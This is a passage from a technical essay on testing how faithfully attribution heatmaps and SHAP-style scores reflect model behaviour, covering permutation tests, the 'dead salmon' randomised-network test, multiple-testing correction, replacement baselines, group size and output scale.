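$$\text{sd}(F) = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}$$

When the scores are equally spaced, SaCo equals Spearman's rho and the formula for its standard deviation reduces to $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1/3 for ten groups. A single picture's coefficient must then be at least about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so a coefficient of 0.4558 would not be significant.

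The threshold is different for unevenly spaced scores. Suppose a heatmap is black outside its top tenth, so nine of the ten groups have a score of zero. Its coefficient is 1 whenever the bright group has the largest influence. This happens in one shuffle out of ten, so the best possible result has a p-value of 0.10. An experimenter who compared that coefficient with the threshold of 0.56 would wrongly call it significant, so the reference distribution has to come from the heatmap's own scores.

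The test also works for low coefficients. Chen and Nordling's worst clip for Beyond Intuition had a SaCo of −0.53 with eight groups. If the scores were equally spaced, about one shuffle in ten would produce a coefficient that low, so this is weak evidence that the clip's heatmap was systematically reversed.

### Pairs, pictures and people

The significance test shuffles the influences rather than treating each pair of groups as a separate coin toss. Suppose that, of the 45 pairs formed by ten groups, 29 are in the expected order and the other 16 are reversed. Shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.15. Treating the pairs as 45 fair coin tosses would make the result look significant, because the probability of at least 29 heads is about 0.04.

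The two figures differ because the pairs share groups. Each group's influence is used in nine pairs, so one unusually low influence can reverse several pairs at once. The order of some pairs also determines the order of others. If A has more influence than B, and B has more than C, then A must have more than C. Forty-five independent coin flips have about 35 trillion possible outcomes, but ten influences have only 3.6 million possible orders. Counting the pairs as independent observations therefore exaggerates the evidence.

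When experimenters average over a dataset, the unit of observation is the input. A thousand pictures with 45 pairs each provide 1,000 observations, one coefficient per picture, not 45,000. For example, Satkiewicz and colleagues report a mean faithfulness correlation of 0.241 for the plain gradient. The standard deviation over 1,000 pictures is 0.36, so the standard error is $0.36/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.011, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.26. The mean for Integrated Gradients, 0.244, is well inside that interval.

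A comparison of two methods should use the difference between their coefficients on each picture, because some pictures are easier than others for every method. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. An experimenter can flip the signs of the differences at random many times and check how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

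Sometimes even a single input is too small a unit for the test. Chen and Nordling's clips show 12 people, so a claim about new people should be tested on 12 averages, one per person. Likewise, a claim about an architecture needs several trained networks, because testing a thousand pictures on one network supports a claim only about that network.

A large sample can make a trivial effect significant. If the scores are equally spaced, the average coefficient of 1,000 pictures needs to exceed only about 0.017 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The two averages for relevance propagation in Wu and colleagues' comparison, 0.0120 and 0.0155, would both be below this threshold. With the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, the threshold would fall to about 0.0025 and both averages would be well above it, even though violations would still make up about 49% of the total attribution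 gap. A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value here because it also shows how small the effect is.

### Three null hypotheses

Besides shuffling the influences, the experimenter can define "no information" through random attribution, which means repeating the whole test many times with new random scores for the pixels.

One can work out how SaCo behaves on random scores without running the model. Every pixel is equally likely to receive a given score, so either group in a pair is equally likely to have the larger influence. Each pair's expected contribution is then zero, and so is the expected coefficient if there are no ties. This agrees with the near-zero averages that Wu and colleagues measured. Scores drawn from a uniform distribution produce almost equally spaced group scores, so with ten groups the coefficients vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/3.

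Uniform random scores are therefore a poor reference for a heatmap with one bright spot, because its coefficient would vary more by chance. Moving the heatmap's own pixel scores to random positions preserves the spacing between their values. But if no influences are tied, shuffling the influences gives the same reference distribution and takes far less computation. Random attribution is more useful for deletion-based measures, which have no fixed chance level.

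Rejecting either null hypothesis shows that the scores contain some information about influence, but not that the information comes from the model. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed heatmap that marks the centre of every picture would probably beat both shuffled influences and random scores, even though it is the same for every model.

The third null hypothesis addresses this problem with a baseline in which the same explanation method is run on a network with the same architecture but randomised weights. This network has learned nothing, so if the method does equally well on it, the method's success on the trained network must come from something other than what that network learned.

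### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

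The paper applies the term to any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heatmaps still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. The proposed test has four steps.

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits a network. For attribution methods, the paper suggests the correlation between scores and the measured effects of interventions, so SaCo would also qualify.
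2. Compute $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network.
3. Create $B$ randomised networks, run the explanation method on each, and compute $T$ for each explanation on the network it explains.
4. Count how many of these values are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$ and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the possible outcomes. Otherwise, an experimenter who drew only a few random networks could report a p-value of zero. The correction keeps the chance of a false positive at the 5% level to at most 5% for any $B$. The number of random networks only limits how small the p-value can get. The minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, with twenty networks and 0.0099 with a hundred.

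Instead of randomising all the weights, an experimenter can reinitialise a single block of the network, use a partly trained version or shuffle the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that researchers can answer different questions with these alternatives and should report which one they used.

#### Results from probing

The paper's experiments use probes, simple models that predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every probe did much better than random guessing. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than these at any layer.

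Random guessing was too weak a baseline because a review's words already indicate much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers still scored significantly higher than the randomised networks.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of pythia-160m, a small language model. As a baseline, the researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its initial word representations. The trained model's final layers beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations. But the word representations alone beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations, so most of the apparent geographical knowledge was already present before the first layer.

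#### A difficulty with attribution scores

The test suits probing better than attribution. A probe is supposed to find something that training put into the network, so it should do worse on a random network, whereas an attribution method should describe any network it is given, including a random one.

Occlusion is the clearest example of the problem because its scores can match the influences by construction in every network, trained or not. $T$ is then always 1 and every random network ties with the trained one, so a perfectly faithful method fails the test with a p-value of 1. This can happen with SaCo even when the random network's influences are tiny, because SaCo uses only their order.

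The experimenter could avoid this by computing heatmaps from the randomised networks but comparing all of them with the influences measured in the *trained* network. Occlusion should then pass, since a random network is unlikely to depend on the same parts of the picture as the trained one. The fixed heatmap of the centre would fail because it would be the same for every network. The drawback is that each new heatmap sorts the pixels into different groups, so 100 random networks and ten groups would require 1,000 additional runs of the trained model for every picture.

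### Tests against random scores and random order

Researchers have compared attribution methods with random baselines for years. In an early large study, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight image datasets, using a small convolutional network and two ResNets. They used 256 correctly classified images from each dataset to test whether each method did significantly better on each metric than a "pseudo-method" that assigns random values.

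Some of the 13 metrics used random subsets of features, and the others used cumulative deletion. Testing every available combination of method, metric and dataset would take almost 1,400 tests. Even if no method were better than random, about 70 of these would have p-values below 0.05.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), a much smaller study, shows what a significant average does and doesn't establish. Kechyn trained a neural network to predict grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of store and product. He drew 30 of these series at random and removed parts of the input, both in order of attributed importance and in random order. Each order produced a curve, and the difference between the two curves gave one number per series. He then used a t-test to check whether the average of these numbers differed from zero. He also ran an insertion test, which added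 parts of the input instead of removing them.

| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The design correctly counts each series, rather than each removed position, as one observation. The 95% confidence intervals implied by the t-tests are roughly 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion, so the attribution order is probably better than random order on average.

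This result does not mean that the attribution order beats random order on every series. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, it would do worse on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn warns in general terms that the result holds for the population of series, not for each one.

He also repeated the tests with five random seeds for the attribution method's background data, and they were significant every time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky background sample. The sample size is still 30 series, not 150, because every seed uses the same series.

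A more basic concern is that the tests may not have evaluated the paper's main explanations. These explanations divide a forecast among groups such as recent trend and promotions by revealing one group after another. But the deletion and insertion tests rank individual positions, apparently using a gradient-based form of SHAP. If so, the low p-values support the SHAP ranking and not the group contributions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a separate type of failure, which no p-value can correct. The preprint's link to its code is still a placeholder.

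### More than 30 tests

When every null hypothesis is true, a 5% significance level produces one false positive in 20 tests on average. If a researcher runs 30 independent tests under these conditions, there is a 79% chance that at least one will appear significant.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, for example, studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with an autoencoder that splits the activity of one layer into 32,768 features. The researchers trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then scored the features for each probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method.

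The researchers measured influence by changing one feature at a time and recording how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Their full tables contained more than 30 tests, and two had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 such p-values in 30 tests.

#### Correcting for the number of tests

They corrected their results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For $m$ tests at the 5% level, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

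$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. With eight p-values, the smallest must be at most 0.00625 to pass alone, but the requirement is less strict when several are small.

The researchers also ran a larger analysis of all 116 features that were active often enough and that the linear probe used. Four of the eight tests for the linear probe and two of the seven for the neural probe survived correction. The count for the linear probe is misleading because the three attribution methods are mathematically identical for a linear model, so their correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects is counted three times. Without the duplicates, two of four results survive. They are that correlation and one of 0.410 between the probe's own weights and the direction of the effects.

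#### Small samples and overlapping samples

The uncorrected tables contain few significant results, but this is not good evidence that the scores are unrelated to influence, because much of the study's testing used only 20 features at a time. If the true correlation were 0.25, the result would be significant less than one time in five with 20 features and about three times in four with 116.

The researchers also drew ten random samples of 20 features and tested whether the average of the ten correlations differed from zero. For the linear probe and the size of the effects, the average correlation was 0.264, with a p-value of 0.004. But the samples all came from the same 116 features, and any two shared between three and four features on average. Drawing more samples would lower the p-value further without adding any new features. When the researchers tested each sample's correlation separately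 and corrected for all the tests, none of the 150 correlations was significant.

#### A tiny p-value with a trivial cause

A low p-value can also have an uninteresting explanation. The researchers compared how well SHAP scores computed for one sentence and SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences predicted the size of the effects in that sentence. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two by size and compares the positive ranks with the negative ones. For the linear probe, the sentence's own scores predicted better in all 100 sentences, with a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

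The sentence's own scores had an advantage over average scores mostly because they reflect which features are active in that sentence. Many features are inactive in any given sentence, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When the researchers considered only active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe (p = 0.066) and reversed for the neural probe. However, the sentence's own scores were still better at predicting the direction of the effects with both probes.

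#### Checking that the experiment can find an effect

A correlation near zero can mean that the scores are wrong or that the experiment is too insensitive. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, for instance by deleting the only emotional word. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs, and in 70% of another 100 pairs where they added a clause with an emotional word.

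They then checked whether changed features received higher SHAP scores than unchanged ones. When a clause was added, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. When a word was deleted, this happened only 52% of the time. The experiment could therefore detect a real match between scores and known changes, but SHAP scores barely reflected deleted words.

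All the correlations are also limited because the SHAP scores describe the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. A low correlation could therefore mean that a probe uses the features differently from GPT-2, even if the SHAP scores describe the probe correctly.

### Noise in the scores

Plain gradients give the same scores every time for the same input and model. SHAP and LIME usually estimate theirs from random samples, so a second run can reverse the order of two features. If their order disagrees with the measured influences, the cause may be too few samples rather than a fault in the method, so a pair whose order is uncertain should not count as a violation.

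Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D in the photograph are independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1. The 1-point difference between B and C then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.41. Even if B's true score were 1 point higher, a new run would reverse the two about 24% of the time, so the violation between them means little. Leaving it out raises SaCo from 16/28 to 17/27, or 0.63. The violation between B and D remains, because their 5-point difference is more than three standard errors.

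SaCo's weighting by attribution gap is only a partial remedy, because a gap's reliability depends on its standard error as well as its size. The standard error varies with the feature and the number of samples.

#### Verifying the top ranks

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for deciding which ranks are reliable. The tests must account for the experimenter picking out the top feature *because* it has the highest score. Even when several features have equal true scores, one will always come first, and its lead will look larger than it should.

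Their test therefore considers how large the lead would be by chance, given that the feature came first. It compares the top feature with each of the others and uses the largest p-value, so the top feature must beat all of them. If the two scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same standard error $\sigma$ and no third score lies above their midpoint, the p-value for that pair is

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

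where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the photograph, A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.005, and its leads over C and D have smaller ones. A is therefore the verified top group. The procedure then moves on to second place, where B's lead over C has a p-value of 0.48, and stops.

A second procedure checks which features belong to the top $K$, regardless of their order. For $K = 3$, the largest p-value for the photograph is 0.012, so A, B and C are reliably the top three, although the order of B and C is uncertain.

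Both procedures assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP scores, uses the same samples for all features, so its scores are not independent. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore checked the error rates by experiment. They took 30 inputs from each of five datasets and ran both KernelSHAP and a simpler sampling method 50 times on each input. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit.

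The rankings were often unstable. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, the tests could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. A lender who has to state the main reason for refusing a loan might get a different reason by running the same method on the same model again.

More samples help, but the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference between two scores, so half the difference takes four times as many samples. An experimenter also can't keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing makes a significant result by chance more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker propose either using a stricter test that remains valid however many times the results are checked, or discarding the samples for an uncertain pair and drawing a new, larger set.

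Verified ranks show only that the method would give the same order with unlimited samples, and that order could still be wrong about influence. Leaving out uncertain pairs also favors very noisy methods, which would have few verified pairs and so few violations. Experimenters should therefore report how many pairs they left out.

#### Retraining the model

Retraining a model can also change the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines what happens when features are correlated, as a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio often are. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different features. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable rankings in 68%.

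Their Z-test takes $M$ models, trained with different random seeds, and compares the average scores $\bar\varphi_j$ and $\bar\varphi_k$ of two features over the whole dataset:

$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. They recommend using at least five models and treat the order of a pair as unreliable if $Z$ is below 1.96.

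On a breast-cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features, $Z$ had a correlation of −0.89 with how often retraining reversed the order of a pair. Part of this correlation is automatic because both quantities come from the same scores. Random scores gave −0.56. Among the difficult pairs, those with $Z$ below 3, the correlation was −0.61.

When $Z = 1.96$, retraining reverses the pair about 19% of the time with five models and 35% with 25. These rates follow from Caraker and colleagues' own formula, which gives approximately $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, although they state that a $Z$ above 1.96 keeps the rate to at most about 2.5%. The test shows whether the *average* order is clear, and with enough models that order can be clear even if individual models often disagree. To keep reversals to 2.5% with five models, $Z$ would have to be about 4.4. Five models also give a rough estimate of $\hat\sigma_{jk}$,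 so for two features with equal true averages, $Z$ would exceed 1.96 about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

The test should compare each model's scores with the feature influences in that same model. If income has more influence than the debt ratio in one model and less in another, scores that reverse in the same way are faithful to both models, so the reversal is not an order violation. Averaging the scores over all the models and comparing them with the influences in just one could produce violations even if every individual explanation were correct.

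## Measuring the influence of a feature group

An order violation is evidence against the attribution scores only if the measured influences are right. Group B lowers the elephant photograph's SaCo because its measured influence is 0.05, and that number depends on what the experimenter puts in B's place, how many pixels they remove at once, which pixels they remove together and which output of the model they record.

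### The replacement

Besides the mean colour, zero and mask tokens, experimenters replace features with blurred copies of the original, random noise, or plausible content that an inpainting model generates from the surroundings. Zero means black if the program works with raw pixel values, but the average colour of the training pictures if it subtracts that average first. Some tests delete features instead of replacing them. *READ* (2026) uses both methods on video models that process a clip as a sequence of tokens. One version of its test fills the removed regions with the clip's mean, and the other passes only the remaining tokens to the model.

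The replacement can decide which feature has more influence even in a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each of two patches by a weight and adds the results. If patch $i$ has weight $w_i$ and brightness $x_i$, replacing it with brightness $r$ lowers the output by

$$\text{influence}_i = w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

In this example, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Patch 1 has a weight of 4 and a brightness of 0.5, and patch 2 has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9.

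| Replacement | Influence of patch 1 | Influence of patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.4 |
| White | −2.0 | −0.1 |

Patch 1 has more influence than patch 2 when the replacement is black, but less when it is grey. Patch 1 is already mid-grey, so replacing it with mid-grey changes nothing, even though its weight is four times that of patch 2. Each measurement correctly shows how the output would differ if the patch had the replacement colour. But a test that always uses the mean colour will measure little influence for any region close to that colour.

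*Back to the Baseline* contains a more general version of this argument for cumulative deletion ("baseline" is another word for the replacement). When the replacement is zero, the best deletion order for a linear model sorts the features by $w_i x_i$, as do Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the size of the average effect depends only on $w_i$, and the paper concludes that the plain gradient is then optimal. The proof seems to have a sign error, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the model's output, so the gradient's order would be the worst for deletion. The gradient does match the noise effects once the sign is reversed, and the main point, that no single ranking is best for both replacements, still holds.

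### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks have a problem that the linear model doesn't. Training shapes a classifier's behaviour on pictures like those in its training set, and few photographs contain a flat grey square. On a picture that does, the output may depend partly on arbitrary details of training, such as the random initial weights. The measured influence then combines the effect of losing the group's information with the effect of the unfamiliar input.

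The second effect can distort a pairwise test only if it differs between groups, because adding the same constant to every influence leaves their order unchanged. It probably does differ, since a grey patch hardly shows on an elephant's body but looks like a solid object in a bright sky. The test could therefore overestimate the influence of the sky.

Replacements that make pictures less strange tend to leave more information behind. *Back to the Baseline* measured both properties for the replacements in common use. It used the fall in the model's logits (its raw class scores) to measure how much information a replacement removed, and the distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation to measure strangeness. None of the replacements did well on both. Most also failed a simple check, because the model still confidently predicted some class when the replacement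 filled the whole picture.

Filling a removed region by inpainting can put back the evidence that the experimenter wanted to remove. In a well-known example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, so the snow seems to have no influence. The inpainting model also fills the gap with snow when the experimenter removes the dog, which adds evidence for the husky prediction.

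Their own method optimises a separate replacement image for each model so that the activity just before the network's last layer is close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the fixed replacements. But a patch of this image pasted into a photograph still has visible edges, and zero activity for the whole image doesn't guarantee that a single patch is neutral.

#### How rankings change with the replacement

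The researchers also computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using ResNet50. The replacements included noise, single colours, shuffled regions and pictures with some frequencies removed. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that the researchers consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. Insertion rankings were more stable on ResNet50, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, so the score mostly measures how the model behaves on such pictures. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not produce a stable ranking.

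The findings apply to single-group removal to different degrees. The result for linear models applies completely, because a cumulative drop in such a model is the sum of the single drops. The problem with inpainting also applies, since it arises as soon as one region is missing. The unstable rankings, however, come from deletion runs that remove more and more of a picture, and only the first step of a run, removing the top group, also occurs in a pairwise test. Removing a tenth of a picture should cause less trouble than removing half of it, but these experiments don't show how much less.

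*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) provides some evidence on how much of the accuracy loss comes from the network's unfamiliarity with blank patches. The researchers divided each ImageNet picture into 16 patches and set to zero the patch whose removal did the most damage. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 42%. After further training on pictures with a random patch missing, its accuracy fell only from 77% to 54% in the same test. The loss shrank from 34 to 23 percentage points, so up to a third of the original loss may have come from unfamiliarity with blank patches. The true share could be smaller, because the extra training may also have taught the network to make better use of the remaining patches.

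Experimenters commonly use several replacements as a precaution. Schinagl and colleagues average their deletion and insertion scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary replacement, but it hides any disagreement between them. For a pairwise test with ten groups, each additional replacement needs only ten more model runs, so the coefficients can easily be reported separately. If a pair of groups changes its order between black and blur, the experimenter has little reason to count that pair as a violation.

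### Group size

Removing one of the $K$ groups removes a fifth of the image when $K = 5$, a tenth when $K = 10$ and a twentieth when $K = 20$. Wu and colleagues computed SaCo on ImageNet for all three values of $K$ and averaged the scores over the three vision transformers from 2021 that they used throughout. The table leaves out two forms of relevance propagation whose scores stayed close to zero.

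| Method | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.6041 | 0.4558 | 0.3651 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.5680 | 0.3902 | 0.2906 |
| Partial LRP | 0.4628 | 0.3066 | 0.2282 |
| Rollout | 0.3372 | 0.2453 | 0.1956 |
| Raw attention | 0.3200 | 0.1835 | 0.1411 |
| ATTCAT | 0.3178 | 0.3629 | 0.3617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1659 | 0.1142 | 0.1000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1585 | 0.1647 | 0.1785 |

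Most coefficients fall as the groups get smaller. Wu and colleagues call the decline slight for most methods, but Transformer-MM's coefficient falls by 40% between $K = 5$ and $K = 20$, and Partial LRP's falls by half. ATTCAT, which combines attention weights with gradients, rises from sixth place to third and then to second as the number of groups increases. It trails Transformer-MM by 0.29 with five groups but by only 0.003 with 20, so testing with a single group count could make ATTCAT look either mediocre or joint best.

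The ranks of the other methods change less with $K$. The rank correlation of the ten methods' average coefficients is 0.92 between $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, and 0.96 between $K = 10$ and $K = 20$. The underlying coefficients agree much less. Their correlation between $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, averaged over models and methods, is only 0.61, apparently because the coefficients of individual pictures vary. The choice of $K$ therefore matters more for deciding whether to trust one heatmap than for comparing methods over a whole dataset.

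A lower coefficient at a higher $K$ doesn't necessarily mean weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the coefficients produced by chance are also smaller at a higher $K$. For equally spaced scores, the standard deviation of a single picture's coefficient under random shuffling is 0.50 with five groups, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with 20. Transformer-MM's average coefficient is 1.2 of these standard deviations with five groups, 1.4 with ten and 1.6 with 20, so by this measure its results get slightly better as the groups get smaller.

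Large groups are more likely to contain both of two features that can substitute for each other. But they also make the altered picture stranger, and they can't reveal mistakes in the order of the features inside them. Small groups can make it hard to compare methods. In Hesse and colleagues' single-removal test with 64 patches, most methods had rank correlations between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell good methods from bad ones. They also found that Grad-CAM and related methods, whose heatmaps are coarse, did slightly better with fewer patches. Similarly, Grad-CAM's SaCo is just ahead of Integrated Gradients' with five groups but well behind with 20.

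### Group shape

The shape of SaCo's groups depends on the heatmap. The top tenth of pixels might cover most of the elephant's body if the heatmap is smooth, or be thousands of pixels scattered across the picture if it is grainy. Removing the body takes away an object, but removing scattered pixels looks more like adding noise, and the elephant remains visible whichever tenth is missing. The groups of a grainy heatmap may therefore have such similar influences that small details determine their order. This difference in shape could account for part of the difference in SaCo scores between methods that produce smooth heatmaps and methods that produce grainy ones.

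A group that follows an object's outline causes another problem, which researchers call information leakage. If the experimenter paints the elephant's body a uniform grey, the picture still contains a grey elephant shape. A classifier that responds to outlines might recognise it, which would make the group seem less influential than it is and penalise the heatmaps that fit the object best.

Hesse and colleagues avoid leakage by using the same grid of patches for every picture. Their proof is short. The information that a mask $M$ carries about the class $C$ is

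$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, knowing the class doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the mask. The two terms are then equal and the difference is zero.

Comparing methods on a fixed grid also takes fewer model runs. Ten methods with ten groups each need 101 runs per picture if every method forms its own groups, but only 11 if they share the same ones. Sharing groups also makes the comparison fairer, because all ten methods are tested against the same measured influences. However, the grid cuts through objects, and the test does not measure differences within a patch. SaCo's formula works with a fixed grid too, provided the patches are of equal size.

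How an experimenter divides a picture can change the kind of response the model gives. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) separates the response to altered inputs into these three components. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, revealing the picture in nested patches raised the total response by about 80%, but most of the increase came from contradiction and fragility rather than evidence. A procedure that changes the output more is therefore not necessarily better at finding what the model relies on.

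### The output scale

Logits have no upper or lower limit. The softmax function converts the logit $z_c$ of each class $c$ into a probability:

$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_{\hat{y}}}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The probability can't exceed 1, so it saturates when the model is very confident. Suppose there are only two classes and the logit of "elephant" is 12 points above the logit of the other class. Lowering it by 2 points reduces the probability of "elephant" by only 0.00004. The same change would reduce the probability by 0.46 if the lead were 1 point. Averaging the drop in probability over pictures therefore gives very little weight to the most confident predictions.

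Saturation alone doesn't change the order of the influences in a picture, so SaCo is unaffected unless rounding creates ties. But the logit and the probability can still disagree about the order, because the probability also depends on the other classes:

| Picture | Logit of "elephant" | Logit of "rhinoceros" | Probability of "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Ear replaced | 7 | 5 | 0.88 |
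| Trunk replaced | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |

The ear has more influence on the "elephant" logit (3 points against 1), but the trunk has more influence on the probability (0.49 against 0.11). This is because replacing the trunk lowers the "elephant" logit only slightly but makes "rhinoceros" much more likely. The probability is more suitable for explaining why the model chose "elephant" *rather than* another class, and the logit for finding the evidence for "elephant" alone.

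The attribution scores should explain the same output that the experimenter measures. Hesse and colleagues found that almost every method did better with scores computed from the logit instead of the probability, and they recommend the logit. But they also measured influence as a drop in the logit, which gives those scores an advantage. Measuring the drop in probability might have favoured scores computed from the probability.

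### Networks with known influences

All these choices would matter less if the experimenter already knew what the model relied on. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ensures this by setting a network's weights by hand. The main network finds the most common colour in a picture of coloured patches on a dark grey background. Its first part detects each colour, its second part counts the pixels, and the counts become the logits. One of the networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, roughly half as many as a small trained image classifier.

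Under this design, every coloured pixel influences the output, pixels of the same colour have equal influence, and the background has none. A pixel of another colour has no influence on the target colour's logit but has a negative influence on its probability.

Zhang and colleagues compared the heatmaps with this known answer using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and most relevant pixels receive some. A method passed if its F1 score reached 0.5. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of its attribution scores, but failed when they tested the positive and negative scores separately. LIME passed with one algorithm for dividing the picture into segments and failed with another.

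The occlusion result is the most relevant to pairwise tests because occlusion scores are measured influences. Occlusion passed when it filled the gaps with the true background colour, RGB (20, 20, 20) on a 0–255 scale, and failed when it used an incorrect replacement. Integrated Gradients passed with that background colour but failed with black. A person would hardly notice the difference between these two colours, but it can determine whether a measured influence is correct.

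They also tested the effect of strange inputs by adding connections that disturb the count whenever a picture contains an unknown colour. For networks with and without these connections, they ranked the explanation methods by three common tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. Sensitivity-N, like faithfulness correlation, replaces random subsets of features. The table gives the rank correlations.

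| Test | Without the disturbance | With the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The disturbance lowered all three correlations and left insertion essentially uncorrelated with the known answer. But even without it, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with that answer, so strange inputs aren't the only problem. One likely reason is that the F1 score uses the sizes of the attribution scores, whereas insertion and deletion use only their order.

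A hand-built network can expose a faulty method, but Zhang and colleagues are explicit that passing the test doesn't prove a method faithful to other models. Their colour-counting networks are convolutional, with no transformers among them, and are much tidier than trained networks. The test can show whether a heatmap separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, and positive from negative ones. It can't check how the heatmap ranks the relevant pixels, because all pixels of a colour matter equally and so have no correct ranking.

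### Datasets that force a model to use a feature

It would be easier to train a network normally on artificial data in which only certain features indicate the class, but the network may not use all of those features. Zhang and colleagues trained one that reached 100% accuracy without using the objects in the centre of the picture, because those at the edge were enough to identify the class.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ruled out most such shortcuts in real photographs. They took pairs of similar bird species and assigned each picture a new label at random, so that the birds no longer indicated the class. They then altered only the pictures in one class, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A model that doesn't use the alteration can't expect to be right more than half the time, so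 one that reaches 95% must be relying on the altered region.

The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered pictures. A model can use the absence of a watermark in the corner as evidence for the other class, in which case a heatmap that highlights the empty corner is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using ResNet-34, a 2015 design, and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. Almost all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region, but none of the five explanation methods consistently put it there. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave it only 69% of the attribution on average, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence.

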